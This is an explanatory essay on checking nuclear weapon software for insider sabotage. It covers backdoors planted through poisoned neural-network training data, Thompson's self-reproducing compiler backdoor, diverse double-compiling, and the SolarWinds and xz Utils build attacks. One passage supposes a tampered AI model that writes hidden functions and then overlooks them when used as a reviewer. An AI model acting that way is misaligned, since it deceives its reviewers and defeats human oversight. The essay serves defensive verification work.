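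The NNSA's program against subversion is called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance. The agency requested $48.9 million for it as a new subprogram in its 2023 budget, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The money was to help prevent, detect and limit subversion of the weapons and of the facilities that design, make and test them. It makes sense to include the facilities, because an insider who can alter test equipment may not need to hide sabotage from the tests.

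In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NNSA had adopted most of the basic security practices for the digital systems in its weapons but had no strategy for managing the cyber risks specific to them. The Record's *US nuclear security administration criticized by watchdog over cybersecurity failures* reports that the auditors also found that three of seven contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. This matters because a subcontractor's programmer can be as much an insider as Lu was.

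GAO's follow-up, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), examined the NNSA's progress in listing its systems and assessing the risks. Work on the risks to specific weapons and manufacturing equipment was still at an early stage, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. The NNSA estimated that it might have hundreds of thousands of systems for running and monitoring equipment, but it had no complete list of them, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats*. Without a complete list, the NNSA can't work out who is able to change each system or make sure that no one can do it alone.

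The agency may have fixed these problems since, but audits of policies and inventories can't show whether anyone has subverted a weapon. Much of ordinary cybersecurity also aims to keep out people without authorized access, which Lauffenburger and Lu both had when they planted their code.

### When the work is a training run

Two-person control works only if the second person understands what the first is doing. A trained technician can see at once that a colleague is opening the wrong panel. Code takes longer to check because a reviewer may have to read much of a program to see what one line does, but the reviewer can still work it out from the text.

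The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how different the two reviewers are. If each finds half of all hidden functions, together they miss a quarter when their misses are unrelated, but half, the same as one reviewer alone, when they miss the same functions. Using separate companies with separate procedures should make unrelated misses more likely.

A second person can check whether a colleague training a neural network follows the agreed steps, such as loading the approved examples, starting the approved program and storing the resulting weights without editing them. If an engineer typed in the three backdoor weights of the earlier three-unit network by hand after training, a colleague would object, even without knowing what the weights did, because nobody is supposed to type in weights.

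Now suppose the saboteur's job is to choose the training examples, and the training program produces the same three weights from them. The colleague would see someone following the correct procedure throughout. Two-person control would protect the weights from tampering after training, but it would not stop the saboteur from corrupting the training through the choice of examples.

The colleague could check the examples too. With three switches this is easy, since an example that shows consent with both keys off is plainly wrong. But checking ten million photographs at one per second, eight hours a day, would take one person 347 working days. That person would also have to recognize planted examples, and some kinds of poisoned training data look normal.

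A second company could train its own network and compare the two. But developers often start from a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their task. If both companies started from the same one, they could inherit the same backdoor, even if they shared no managers, staff or training examples.

### When an AI model writes the code

When AI writes the code, it is hard to tell whom the independence rules apply to, because officials following the manual check contracts and employment records, and a model has neither.

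A developer might use a model to write the code that checks a crew's consent, and the review company might use the same model to search that code for sabotage. The two companies could still meet the manual's requirements on ownership, management, hiring and secrecy. The reviewers could even get the model directly from its supplier, as the manual recommends for tools. But an insider at the supplier might be able to tamper with the model so that it writes a hidden function for the developer and overlooks it for the reviewers. Even without sabotage, the model might miss mistakes in code it wrote.

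The Department of Defense requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to critical functions, which makes someone responsible for each change. But a programmer who writes a function has usually thought about each line, while a person who approves a model's work is already acting as a reviewer rather than an author, often of more code than they could have written.

Treating the model as a member of the developer's staff would be safest. Its approver would count as the first person, and the second would be a reviewer at the other company who did not rely on the same model. The Safety Center could check this by comparing the developer's required record of models with the reviewers' own list of tools. This check matters because two companies that acquire their tools independently can still choose the same AI model or compiler.

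## The compiler that hides its own sabotage

An independent rebuild cannot expose sabotage that a shared compiler adds to both copies of a program. Reading the compiler's source code may not expose it either, because a saboteur can remove every trace of the sabotage from the source and still keep it going in the compiler's object code. Two reviewers described this problem to the US Air Force in 1974.

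### From an Air Force review to Bell Labs

The reviewers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, were assessing the security of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer. The programmer Russ Cox writes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) that Karger and Schell suggested customers require source code to inspect a system on delivery, and that they described the sabotaged compiler as an obstacle to doing so.

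The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so engineers used the existing compiler to build each new version. A backdoor, which the reviewers called a "trap door", could therefore pass from each version to the next. The reviewers thought this was harder than planting other trap doors but "quite practical to implement". David A. Wheeler quotes them in his doctoral dissertation on detecting the attack, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

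Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, read the review at Bell Labs and implemented the idea. Cox dates Thompson's code to between June 1974 and June 1975, within about a year of the review. Thompson explained how he did it in his lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). By then he could no longer find the review, so he cited it as "Unknown Air Force Document".

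### How the sabotage survives recompilation

Thompson started with a program that prints its own source code. This sounds impossible, because the program would have to contain its complete text, which would have to contain the text again, and so on. The solution is to store the text once, with a placeholder where the stored text itself belongs, and to fill in the placeholder when printing. Cox gives a one-line example in the language Python:

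```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The stored text is the part in quotation marks, where `%r` is the placeholder and `%%` prints as a single percent sign. Thompson pointed out that such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of other code.

His second step was to show that a compiler's object code can contain information that its source does not. Programmers using the language C type `\n` for a new line, and the compiler has to turn those two characters into the number for a new line, which is 10. Whoever first adds this feature must write the number into the compiler's source:

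```
if next_character == 'n': return 10
```

After compiling and installing that version, they can replace the number:

```
if next_character == 'n': return '\n'
```

The new line of code looks circular, but it works because the installed compiler already turns `'\n'` into 10. The number is now only in the object code, so nobody can learn it from the current source, and each version of the compiler puts it into the next one.

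The third step combines the other two. The saboteur adds two pieces of code to the compiler. When the compiler processes the login program, the first piece makes that program also accept a secret password. When the compiler processes its own source code, the second piece inserts both pieces again. The second piece needs the method from the self-printing program because it has to insert a copy of itself.

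The saboteur compiles this altered source once, installs the result and puts the original source back. From then on, anyone who recompiles the clean source gets another sabotaged compiler.

### Thompson's code, run again

In 2023 Cox asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The code was 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and it was simpler than Cox had imagined. It compared each line of source text with a few fixed phrases as the compiler read it in. When it found the line of the login program that encrypts the typed password, it added lines that made the program also accept "codenih" as a password. It identified the compiler by three particular lines in the right order. If a programmer asked to see the text at this stage of compilation, the code did nothing, because the added lines would have been visible.

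The honest compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the sabotaged one 12,918. When Cox compiled the clean compiler source with the sabotaged compiler, the result was again 12,918 bytes. This first copy differed from the sabotaged compiler in six bytes because the compiler stored the name of the source file, but a second copy, made with the first, was identical to the first. A reviewer who rebuilt this compiler with itself would therefore have found a perfect match. Comparing it with an honest copy would have made the extra 2,194 bytes obvious, but a reviewer who had only the sabotaged compiler could not have used it to make an honest copy.

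Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to take the sabotaged compiler, and their login program eventually acquired the backdoor. They noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, because a bug in Thompson's code added one zero byte to its stored text on every round. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the group experimented with the compiler until the self-copying broke, and Thompson was unsure whether they ever understood what they had found. Wheeler had written in his dissertation that nobody detected the attack, but he later corrected this.

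This case gives little reason to expect such sabotage to become apparent on its own. The group noticed a programming mistake, and the version Cox ran doesn't have it. The dissertation also says that Thompson altered the disassembler to hide the added instructions, although the two files Cox ran contain no such change. Air Force reviewers who use a disassembler therefore need to be able to trust it too.

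Thompson's method relied on exact phrases, so if somebody had rewritten a compiler line containing one of them for an innocent reason, the sabotage would have stopped copying itself. But Wheeler points out that an attacker can include several patterns, so that some still work when others fail.

Attackers have tampered with real build systems since then, mostly by simpler means. Cox thinks nobody needs Thompson's backdoor while so many easier attacks are available. That is true of most software, because hardly anyone checks that the program they run matches its source. But reviewers of nuclear weapon software read the source and should rebuild the program, and those checks would defeat many of the easier attacks.

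### What the Air Force rules do about compilers

Under Department of the Air Force rules, the developer and the reviewers should use the same tool chain, meaning the compiler and the other programs that turn source code into a finished program, but each must acquire its own copy. The tools should be the same because two different compilers normally produce different object code from the same source, even when neither has been sabotaged, so a bit-for-bit comparison would fail. But if somebody has sabotaged every copy of the compiler, the sabotage will be on both sides of the comparison.

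Paragraph 8.2.10 of the manual exempts compilers from certification. It recommends mature tools from a reputable supplier, and the Safety Center may rule out particular tools or suppliers based on threat information. Because changing tools calls for another cross-check, a program office has a reason to keep the same compiler for years. Doing so avoids new faults but would also leave any existing backdoor in place.

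The main protection is paragraph 8.2.11, which requires developers to obtain their compilers in a way that prevents anyone from inserting malicious code. The preferred method is a blind purchase, in which the supplier cannot tell that the customer will use the compiler for a nuclear weapon system. This makes it hard for a dishonest employee of the supplier, or someone who intercepts deliveries, to prepare a special copy for the weapon's developer.

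A blind purchase does not help if every copy the supplier ships is sabotaged. Thompson's code identified its target by matching the source text, so it did not depend on the customer's identity. A saboteur who knew a few distinctive lines of a weapon program could sell the same compiler to everyone, and it would behave normally for all other customers. Keeping the weapon's source code secret makes this difficult, but the weapon's programmers know the code. One of them could pass a few lines to an accomplice at the supplier, or write a harmless-looking line that matches a pattern already in the compiler.

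Nor does it protect the compiler after delivery, though the independent rebuild should reveal if an insider has replaced the developer's copy.

The paragraph also exempts the reviewers from verifying how the developer acquired the tools if the developer has included them in a plan for managing supply chain risk. Even a very thorough plan leaves the people under review responsible for this part of the check.

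### Checking one compiler with another

In a short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack. Wheeler worked it out in detail and named it diverse double-compiling. The method uses a second compiler but still ends in a bit-for-bit comparison.

Let A be the object code of the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T a different compiler that the reviewers have reason to trust. Write c(s, X) for the object code that compiler X produces from s. The reviewers first compile the suspect's source with T, and then compile the same source again with the result:

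A₁ = c(s, T)

A₂ = c(s, A₁)

They then check whether A₂ is identical to A.

A₁ will not look like A, because T generates different machine instructions. But if A is honest, both are translations of the same source and should do the same thing. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints 2 + 2 with two different C compilers. The two object files will almost certainly differ, but both will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler and its output is object code, so A and A₁ should produce identical object code from s.

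Suppose somebody had tested Thompson's compiler this way, using an independent C compiler as T. With the file sizes from Cox's run, the results should have been:

| Step | Suspect is honest | Suspect is sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect compiles its own source | 10,724 bytes, matches itself | 12,918 bytes, matches itself |
| T compiles that source, giving A₁ | Clean compiler, different instructions | Clean compiler, different instructions |
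| A₁ compiles the source again, giving A₂ | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Reviewers compare A₂ with the suspect | Match | Mismatch |

The sabotaged code was only in the suspect's object code, and the suspect was not used to make A₁ or A₂. If the supplier built the suspect from an older version's source p, the first step becomes A₁ = c(p, T), and the second stays the same.

T can be slow, lack features or produce code for a different type of processor, as long as it can compile this one source correctly. It may even contain backdoors that don't affect the test. Reviewers could instead compile the weapon software with T, but they would then depend entirely on T. With double-compiling, an attacker has to sabotage both compilers in matching ways, and the reviewers can choose T after the attack or keep their choice secret.

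### What the proof assumes

Wheeler proved that if A₂ and A match, A does exactly what its source specifies. An automatic theorem prover found the proof and a separate program checked its steps, so any doubt is about whether the proof's assumptions hold.

Reviewers must assume that T compiles the source accurately and that the source describes a compiler that can compile that same source. They must also assume that the computers that run the test, and the tools that copy and compare the files, are free of sabotage that would affect the result. They can't prove all this for ordinary equipment, but they can make it more likely by choosing a compiler with a separate history, running the test on a different type of processor, or using an old compiler from well-protected original media. An old compiler is unlikely to contain a trigger for a program written after it.

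A second proof shows that an honest compiler will pass, but it needs more assumptions. The compiler must always produce the same output from the same source, and the output must not depend on details that vary between systems. If A₂ and A differ, at least one assumption is false. The cause could be sabotage or just a date stored in the file, and the reviewers have to find out which.

### Tests on real compilers

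Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers. The first was tcc, a small C compiler, and he used the much larger GNU C compiler, GCC, as T. The files initially differed because tcc mishandled certain numbers and never set two unused bytes to a fixed value. After he corrected for both, the files matched.

The next test used two small Lisp compilers that Wolfgang Goerigk had written, one clean and one containing a version of Thompson's attack. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source code. Double-compiling passed the clean compiler and detected the attack in the other, and the differences between the files pointed to code that looked for a login program.

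The last test used GCC 3.0.4 as the suspect and Intel's compiler as T. Intel's compiler failed on three newer versions of GCC that Wheeler tried. Even with 3.0.4, he had to trace a mismatch to GCC's build instructions, which reused an old library instead of rebuilding it. He had hoped to check a GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora's developers had not recorded enough information to recreate it exactly, so he made his own copy. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports that the company Cygnus had made GCC and related tools fully reproducible in the 1990s, so it was possible to keep such records.

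These tests are good evidence that the method works on a large compiler, given a lot of patience. They are weaker evidence that it detects sabotage, since the only sabotaged compiler was a small research example. All the mismatches in the tcc and GCC tests were harmless, and engineers who have spent weeks tracing such mismatches may be too quick to dismiss the next one.

Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building a whole operating system from source, later used the method in practice. They compiled Mes on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomed this but considered the added confidence limited, because all three tests relied on GCC and shared other components. The developers later added a test with tcc.

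For nuclear weapon software, reviewers could run the test once on each compiler version and keep using the shared tool chain. They would need the compiler's source code, which a commercial supplier might refuse to provide, especially to a customer who won't explain what it is for. They would also need a second compiler for the same language. If none existed, someone would have to write one, but it would only need to support the features that the suspect compiler's source code uses. The manual's rules on acquiring compilers don't call for this test, even though it covers the case that a blind purchase leaves open.

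### The same attack without a compiler

Tools other than the compiler can also carry the attack. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used strip, a program that removes unneeded information from finished object code. NixOS, a version of Linux, normally runs strip on every program after compiling it. Strip is also one of the about twenty ready-made programs that NixOS developers start from when they build the system.

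The researchers replaced only that copy. When NixOS built a new strip from clean source, the old one processed the finished file and inserted the malicious code. The new strip did the same to its successor, and then to the other programs. Of 3,791 programs users could start from the command line, 3,790 contained the inserted code. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. The system built without failures and passed its functional tests, partly because the inserted code stayed silent during builds.

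This attack never reads source code, so edits that would have stopped Thompson's version don't affect it. It also gets past double-compiling if the reviewers change only the compiler, because the sabotaged strip then processes both files. Wheeler had warned that assemblers and other supporting tools could carry a trigger, and he assumed they were clean in his GCC demonstration. A stricter test would replace those tools as well.

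The experiment also shows a possible gap in the Air Force rules. Paragraph 8.2.11 covers tools that "translate source code into machine or object code". Read literally, this excludes strip, whose input is already object code. The rules on the tool chain would still give reviewers their own copy of strip, but that would not help if every copy contained the sabotage.

The researchers deliberately made their code easy to spot, and it works only on certain kinds of program file. The attacker also has to get a tampered file into the starting set, which is a good reason to make that set small. Developers of GNU Guix, another operating system, have reduced theirs to a few hundred bytes and build the other tools from source. A person can realistically inspect that much code, but running it still requires a processor and usually an operating system. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau described a set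 of C tools that starts from the standard Unix command shell.

### Reading the source after a match

Wheeler says a match only allows reviewers to judge the compiler by its source instead of its object code. It does not show that the compiler is harmless, because an accurate translation will contain any sabotage that is in the source, and the test will pass. He gives the example of a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which by default inserted poorly documented calls for collecting usage data into the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not normally detect such calls.

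Somebody therefore still has to read the compiler's source, which may be much longer than the weapon program. Wheeler regards this as a normal review task, and it is easier than reading the object code. But the Air Force does not require compilers to be certified, so its reviewers might have to do a lot of extra work before they could learn much about sabotage from a match.

A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also help a saboteur if it has a bug. In 2015 Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr showed that a programmer could write innocent-looking code that a compiler bug turned into a backdoor. Their example was sudo, a program that gives users administrator rights. The independent rebuild would match because both sides would use a compiler with the same bug, and double-compiling might not flag the compiler because the bug is in its source code. Reviewers would find the backdoor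 only if they knew about the bug, examined the object code or happened to test the right input.

Double-compiling could check the compiler that builds the program around a neural network, though a saboteur might also target the tool that prepares the network for a particular chip. Double-compiling can't check the network's weights, because there is no source code to compare them with.

### Sabotage below the software

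Thompson warned that the attack becomes harder to detect at lower levels of a system. His extreme case was microcode, the built-in instructions that some processors use to carry out a program's instructions. Reviewers can run double-compiling on several types of processor, so that sabotaged hardware is less likely to affect the test. But the weapon will run the finished program on its own processor, and comparing files can't show what that processor will do.

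In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2. A single employee at a chip factory could add the malicious circuit, which can be as small as one gate, the basic unit of a chip's logic. An unlikely sequence of events is needed to activate it. Chips are much harder to compare than files. Wheeler points to an X-ray technique from 2019 that might let designers check a finished chip against its design without damaging it.

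He also suggests using programmable chips, whose circuits the customer sets up after buying them. As with a blind purchase, the manufacturer then knows less about what the chip will do. The manufacturer would have difficulty building in a function that forged a prearm command. A function that shut the chip down would require much less knowledge, and on some chips it could block a safing command.

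## Build-system incidents and what an independent rebuild would have caught

The Air Force manual recommends an independent rebuild with a bit-for-bit comparison. Whether this exposes sabotage depends on where the saboteur gets in. Investigators later worked this out in detail for two attacks on civilian software, SolarWinds and xz Utils. In the early 1990s, engineers on a British reactor project went further than a rebuild and compared the meaning of the object code with that of the source code.

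### SolarWinds: a source file swapped during the build

Much of the US government used Orion, a program SolarWinds sells for managing computer networks. In December 2020 the public learned that intruders had put a backdoor called SUNBURST into Orion's updates. The security firm CrowdStrike helped investigate, and its analysis, *SUNSPOT*, explains how the intruders did it.

The intruders installed a tool on a SolarWinds build server, a computer that compiles software for release. The tool checked once a second for a running copy of MSBuild, the Microsoft program that manages compilation. When it found one, it read MSBuild's launch command to check whether it was building Orion. If so, the tool replaced one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version containing the backdoor before the compiler read it. When the build finished, the tool put the original file back.

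A developer who opened the file before or after a build would have seen the original code. The added code never entered the repository, the shared store of source code and its change history. The intruders also avoided breaking builds, since developers would have investigated a failure. The tool changed the file only if its digital fingerprint matched the version the intruders had prepared for. The added code turned off compiler warnings for itself so that they would not appear in the build log.

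SolarWinds then signed the finished product and sent it to customers as an ordinary update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. It could not reveal this change, which came before the signing.

An independent rebuild would very likely have caught this. Reviewers who compiled a copy of the repository on their own build machine would have used the unmodified source file, so their program would have lacked the backdoor and differed from the one SolarWinds shipped. They might also have caught the intruders earlier. In October 2019, about four months before the real backdoor, SolarWinds shipped an update containing code that the intruders had modified as a trial, and that update would have differed from a rebuild too.

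The rebuild needs to be on a separate machine. A second build on the SolarWinds server would have matched the first, because the attackers' tool would have swapped the file again. Untampered builds of Orion would also have had to be identical every time, or the backdoor would have been one difference among many.

### xz Utils: a build step that was only in the release archive

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools, and many Linux programs use its library, liblzma. In early 2024, somebody with a maintainer's authority to change the project and publish releases put a backdoor into two versions, which Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates to late February and March 9. The software developer Andres Freund found the backdoor and described it on a security mailing list (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

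Freund considered whether an outsider had taken over the maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because the same person had been discussing supposed fixes for the resulting errors on several mailing lists. Liguori (2024) pointed out in the same discussion that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key so, as with SolarWinds, a valid signature did not show that the software was free of sabotage.

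The malicious code itself was in the repository, in two compressed files that the attacker had labelled as test data, one of them as corrupt. A compression project needs damaged files for testing, so an unreadable file didn't look suspicious, although no test in the first of the two versions used either file.

To unpack them, the attacker added one line, absent from the repository, to a build script in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributors download. When a distributor's computer prepared to compile the library, that line started a script that swapped certain characters in the "corrupt" file, turning it into a valid compressed file. The script unpacked this file and ran the contents, which extracted ready-made object code from the other test file and built it into the library.

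If reviewers had rebuilt the library from the archive, their computer would have run the same line and unpacked the same object code. The result would have matched the distributor's version, correctly confirming that the distributor's library came from the archive without revealing the sabotage.

The script also checked where it was running, and added the backdoor only on Linux with a common type of processor and the usual GNU tools, and only while building a package in one of the two main Linux formats. Freund suspected that the attacker included the last condition to hinder investigators, since anyone who compiled the archive by hand would get a clean library. Reviewers doing a rebuild would normally copy the distributor's setup as closely as possible, because otherwise even honest builds might differ. This setup would have met all of the script's conditions.

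Comparing the archive with the repository would have worked better, because it would have shown the extra line in a script that xz's repository did not use. Reviewers who built the library from the repository would also have got a clean version that did not match the distributed one.

Comparing release archives with repositories is difficult because they often differ for harmless reasons, such as files that developers generate just before a release. A July 2026 report by Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes independent rebuilds, describes how researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to match 2,984 Python packages to the exact repository versions they came from. Version labels were enough for 85% of the packages. The other 15% left auditors with more than 10.3 million recorded changes to check. Matching the contents of the files reduced this to under 65,000, which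 is still a lot to read. For a single weapon program, though, reviewers could demand an explanation for every file that differs.

The comparison would not have exposed the malicious test files, since they were the same in both places. If the attacker had also put the extra line in the repository, there would have been no difference to find. More people might have seen the line there, but someone would still have had to recognise what it did.

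Freund found the backdoor because it slowed down logins. On a test version of Debian Linux, he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the sabotaged library and 0.299 seconds without it. The backdoor spent the extra half second searching the login program's memory for what it needed to take over a function that checks login keys. It also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and at first Freund saw no delay when he started the login program by hand. A better programmer might have made the search fast enough to go unnoticed.

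The login program loaded the xz library, liblzma, only indirectly. Debian and several other distributions had modified the program to send status messages to another part of the system, and the code for those messages loaded liblzma. A reviewer who read only the login program's own source would never have opened xz. The Air Force's rule on shared memory would help because it would extend the cross-check to a library loaded this way.

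### Sizewell B: comparing the memory chips with the source

The SolarWinds and xz Utils attackers did not tamper with the compilers. The engineers responsible for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the east of England, wanted a check that did not depend on the compiler working correctly. The station's primary protection system shuts down the reactor when conditions reach safety limits. Its software had about 100,000 lines, mostly in the language PL/M-86 (Ward 1993, in *SAFECOMP '93*). The system was required to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and it had a backup that did not use computers.

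The program was stored in PROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. Pavey and Winsborrow, two engineers at Nuclear Electric, the company building the station, developed a way to show that the contents of the chips were equivalent to the source code. They did this because the translation tools could introduce errors, as they explain in *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (1993). This kind of comparison does not depend on whether a difference is deliberate, although they were not looking for sabotage.

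Ulbrich (2024), in *Verlässliche Systemsoftware*, a set of German university lecture slides, explains the method. The engineers could not turn object code back into the original source, so they translated both into a third language. This was the language of MALPAS, an analysis tool that came out of British defence research. They worked as follows:

1. They split the contents of the chips back into the units that the compiler had produced and disassembled them.
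2. They translated the resulting instructions into the MALPAS language, and did the same with the source code.
3. MALPAS worked out, for each piece of code, a mathematical relation between its inputs and its outputs.
4. The relation from the source became a condition, and MALPAS checked whether the instructions from the chip satisfied it.

Take the earlier code checker, and suppose that its source is honest but a sabotaged compiler has added the secret value. The two relations would be:

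source: accept = matches_current_code(code)

chip: accept = matches_current_code(code) or (code = 0x5D1E93A7C40B286F)

The two formulas disagree for one input out of 2^64. Testing would almost certainly miss the difference, and so would an independent rebuild with the same compiler. MALPAS should report it, because it compares the formulas instead of trying inputs. Diverse double-compiling could also expose such a compiler, but it requires the compiler's source code and a second compiler, neither of which the Sizewell method needs.

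According to Ulbrich, the engineers found 11 discrepancies between the chips and the source, one of them a serious compiler defect. He adds that the results leaked and were never officially published, so these figures are less certain than the description of the method. If they are right, they are a good reason to check object code even when nobody suspects sabotage. A rebuild would have missed the compiler defect, because it would have reproduced the defect and matched the chips exactly.

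The method would probably have exposed the xz backdoor as well, because the engineers would have found object code in the finished library that did not correspond to any of the project's readable source.

PL/M is a simple language, however, and Ulbrich thinks that more complex languages would make the comparison harder and that some compiler optimisations might make it impossible. Engineers had to match some instructions to source statements by hand. The translation also treated 8-, 16- and 32-bit whole numbers alike unless an engineer added the distinction. An 8-bit number that reaches 255 goes back to 0 when the program adds 1, while an ordinary whole number goes on to 256. A saboteur who knew about this gap could try to hide a trigger in it.

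The work was also labor-intensive. The comparison was one of five independent checks, along with reviews of the design and specifications, a separate MALPAS analysis of the source, and about 55,000 randomly generated tests. Ward expected the five checks to take around 250 person-years, or one for every 400 lines, which was as much as the manufacturer's own development and verification had taken.

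The Independent reported on a letter from a professional society whose members still thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The society also warned of gaps in showing that the program met its specification. It recommended improvements, but its acting head of safety-critical software said that Nuclear Electric had "undoubtedly" done a good job.

### Rebuilding a whole Linux distribution

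A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can produce an identical copy. Debian's developers and volunteers now check this for tens of thousands of packages. Their servers recreate the recorded conditions of each original build, rebuild the package, and compare the result with the file that users download.

In May 2026, 97.2% of packages for Debian's next release passed this check on ordinary desktop processors, and 512 source packages failed (Levsen 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). For the current release the figure was 95.6%. That month Debian also began to keep out of its next release any new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing packages that had stopped being reproducible. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages", though he allowed for exceptions in a follow-up message.

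Most failures have mundane causes. Levsen lists timestamps and the names of build folders as the main ones, but notes that the rest might include backdoors. A failure caused by a backdoor would hardly stand out on a list that already has 512 entries. Reviewers of a single weapon program are better placed, because they can trace each difference to its cause and reject the program until no differences remain.

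Other software is much further behind. The July 2026 report by Reproducible Builds also covers a study of 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers then wrote rules for recognising harmless differences, which let them accept 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. Such rules are useful for ordinary software, but a saboteur who reads them could hide a change among the differences that reviewers ignore. Requiring identical files would be safer for nuclear weapon software.

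Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions, published between 2018 and 2026, that had all passed the comparison when they were new. The researchers rebuilt 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% passed overall. Most of the versions they could not rebuild relied on software that was no longer available. A weapon can stay in service for decades, so its reviewers would need to store every tool and library used in the certified build.

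### What a matching rebuild proves

The same check can give different results depending on where the fault or sabotage is:

| Check | SolarWinds | xz Utils | Compiler defect at Sizewell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild on a separate machine with the same tools | Mismatch | Match, if built from the archive | Match |
| Compare the release archive with the repository | Nothing to find | Extra line in a build script | Nothing to find |
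| Compare the meaning of the object code with the source | Mismatch | Object code with no readable source | Mismatch |

A matching rebuild proves that the delivered program is what particular tools produce from particular source files. This rules out an attack like the one on SolarWinds, unless the attacker has also compromised the reviewers' machine. It does not prove that the source is free of sabotage, since, as Levsen puts it, insecure software remains insecure when rebuilt reproducibly.

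An independent rebuild is only as good as the review of the source, and reviewers have to treat every file the build reads as part of that source, including scripts, test data and ready-made object code. In xz Utils, the dangerous part was a data file that nobody could read. The original build and the rebuild would likewise both just copy a neural network's weights, unless the reviewers also repeated the training.

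The xz backdoor was discovered because it delayed logins by half a second, and a similar backdoor without the delay might still be in use.

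## Proofs about the limits of reading a program

Once a rebuild has matched, reviewers still have to find any hidden function in the source. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do this for every possible program, and that, under well-studied assumptions, a saboteur can rewrite a program so that nobody can tell whether it contains a backdoor. Both results are less of an obstacle than they seem, because reviewers are free to reject a program they can't follow.

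### No checker works on every program

Suppose a company sells a checker that reads the text of any program and always gives a correct answer. The answer is "launches" if the program would ever issue a launch command, and "never launches" if it would not. A programmer could then write this:

```
program Contrary:
    if checker(text of Contrary) == "never launches":
        issue_launch_command()
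    else:
        stop
```

Contrary needs its own text, which it can produce with the self-printing trick that Thompson used in his compiler attack. It launches if the checker's answer is "never launches", and stops without launching if the answer is "launches". The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general theorem in 1951. No algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem therefore applies to whether a program accepts a code that it should reject, as well as to whether it launches a weapon.

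The theorem does not rule out a weaker checker that answers "never launches" only when it has found a proof, and "not shown" otherwise. It would answer "not shown" for Contrary. It would also give that answer for some programs without sabotage, and their developers would have to rewrite them.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no weapon computer has. With limited memory, the argument about Contrary shows only that a checker for all programs of a given size needs more memory than those programs have, since otherwise one of them could contain the checker. Reviewers can run the checker on a bigger computer. But checking could still take too long, because a program with just 100 bits of memory can be in any of 2^100 states.

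### Restricting the program

Reviewers of nuclear weapon software only have to judge one program at a time, and they can tell its developer how to write it. If every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, the program is certain to finish. If the program reserves all its memory at the start, the number of states it can be in is fixed. The Air Force manual's ban on self-modifying code also helps reviewers. They can reject a program that breaks these rules without proving that anyone meant harm.

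Take a launch controller that is always in one of two states, Safe or Ready, and starts in Safe. It receives one message at a time, and this table is the whole program:

| State | Valid code | Invalid code | Both keys turned | Safing command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ready | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Ready | Ready | Ready | Launch | Safe |

The controller must launch only if a valid code has arrived since it started or last received a safing command. "Launch" appears once, in the Ready row, so it is enough to show that the controller can't be in Ready without such a code. Only a valid code takes it from Safe to Ready, and a safing command always takes it back. Checking the table's eight cells therefore proves the requirement for message sequences of any length, including the more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 messages.

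Suppose a saboteur adds a backdoor, a secret sequence of 30 messages that takes the controller from Safe to Ready without a valid code. A tester who sends 30 random messages has about one chance in a billion billion of hitting it. But the controller needs 29 extra states to track how much of the sequence has arrived, so the table grows to 31 rows, or 124 cells. A model-checking tool would follow every cell from the starting state and record whether a valid code had arrived. It would find the backdoor within 248 steps and could print the 30 messages.

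Listing states stops working when a program stores large numbers. Tools can then compare formulas instead, as MALPAS did for Sizewell B. This works well on a plain comparison with a secret code, but a saboteur could write the comparison differently:

```
if scramble(code) == 0x91C4E07B...: return true
```

If `scramble` is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, neither a tool nor a reader can work out which code the line accepts. A reviewer can still ask why the line is in a launch program, and reject the program if there is no good answer.

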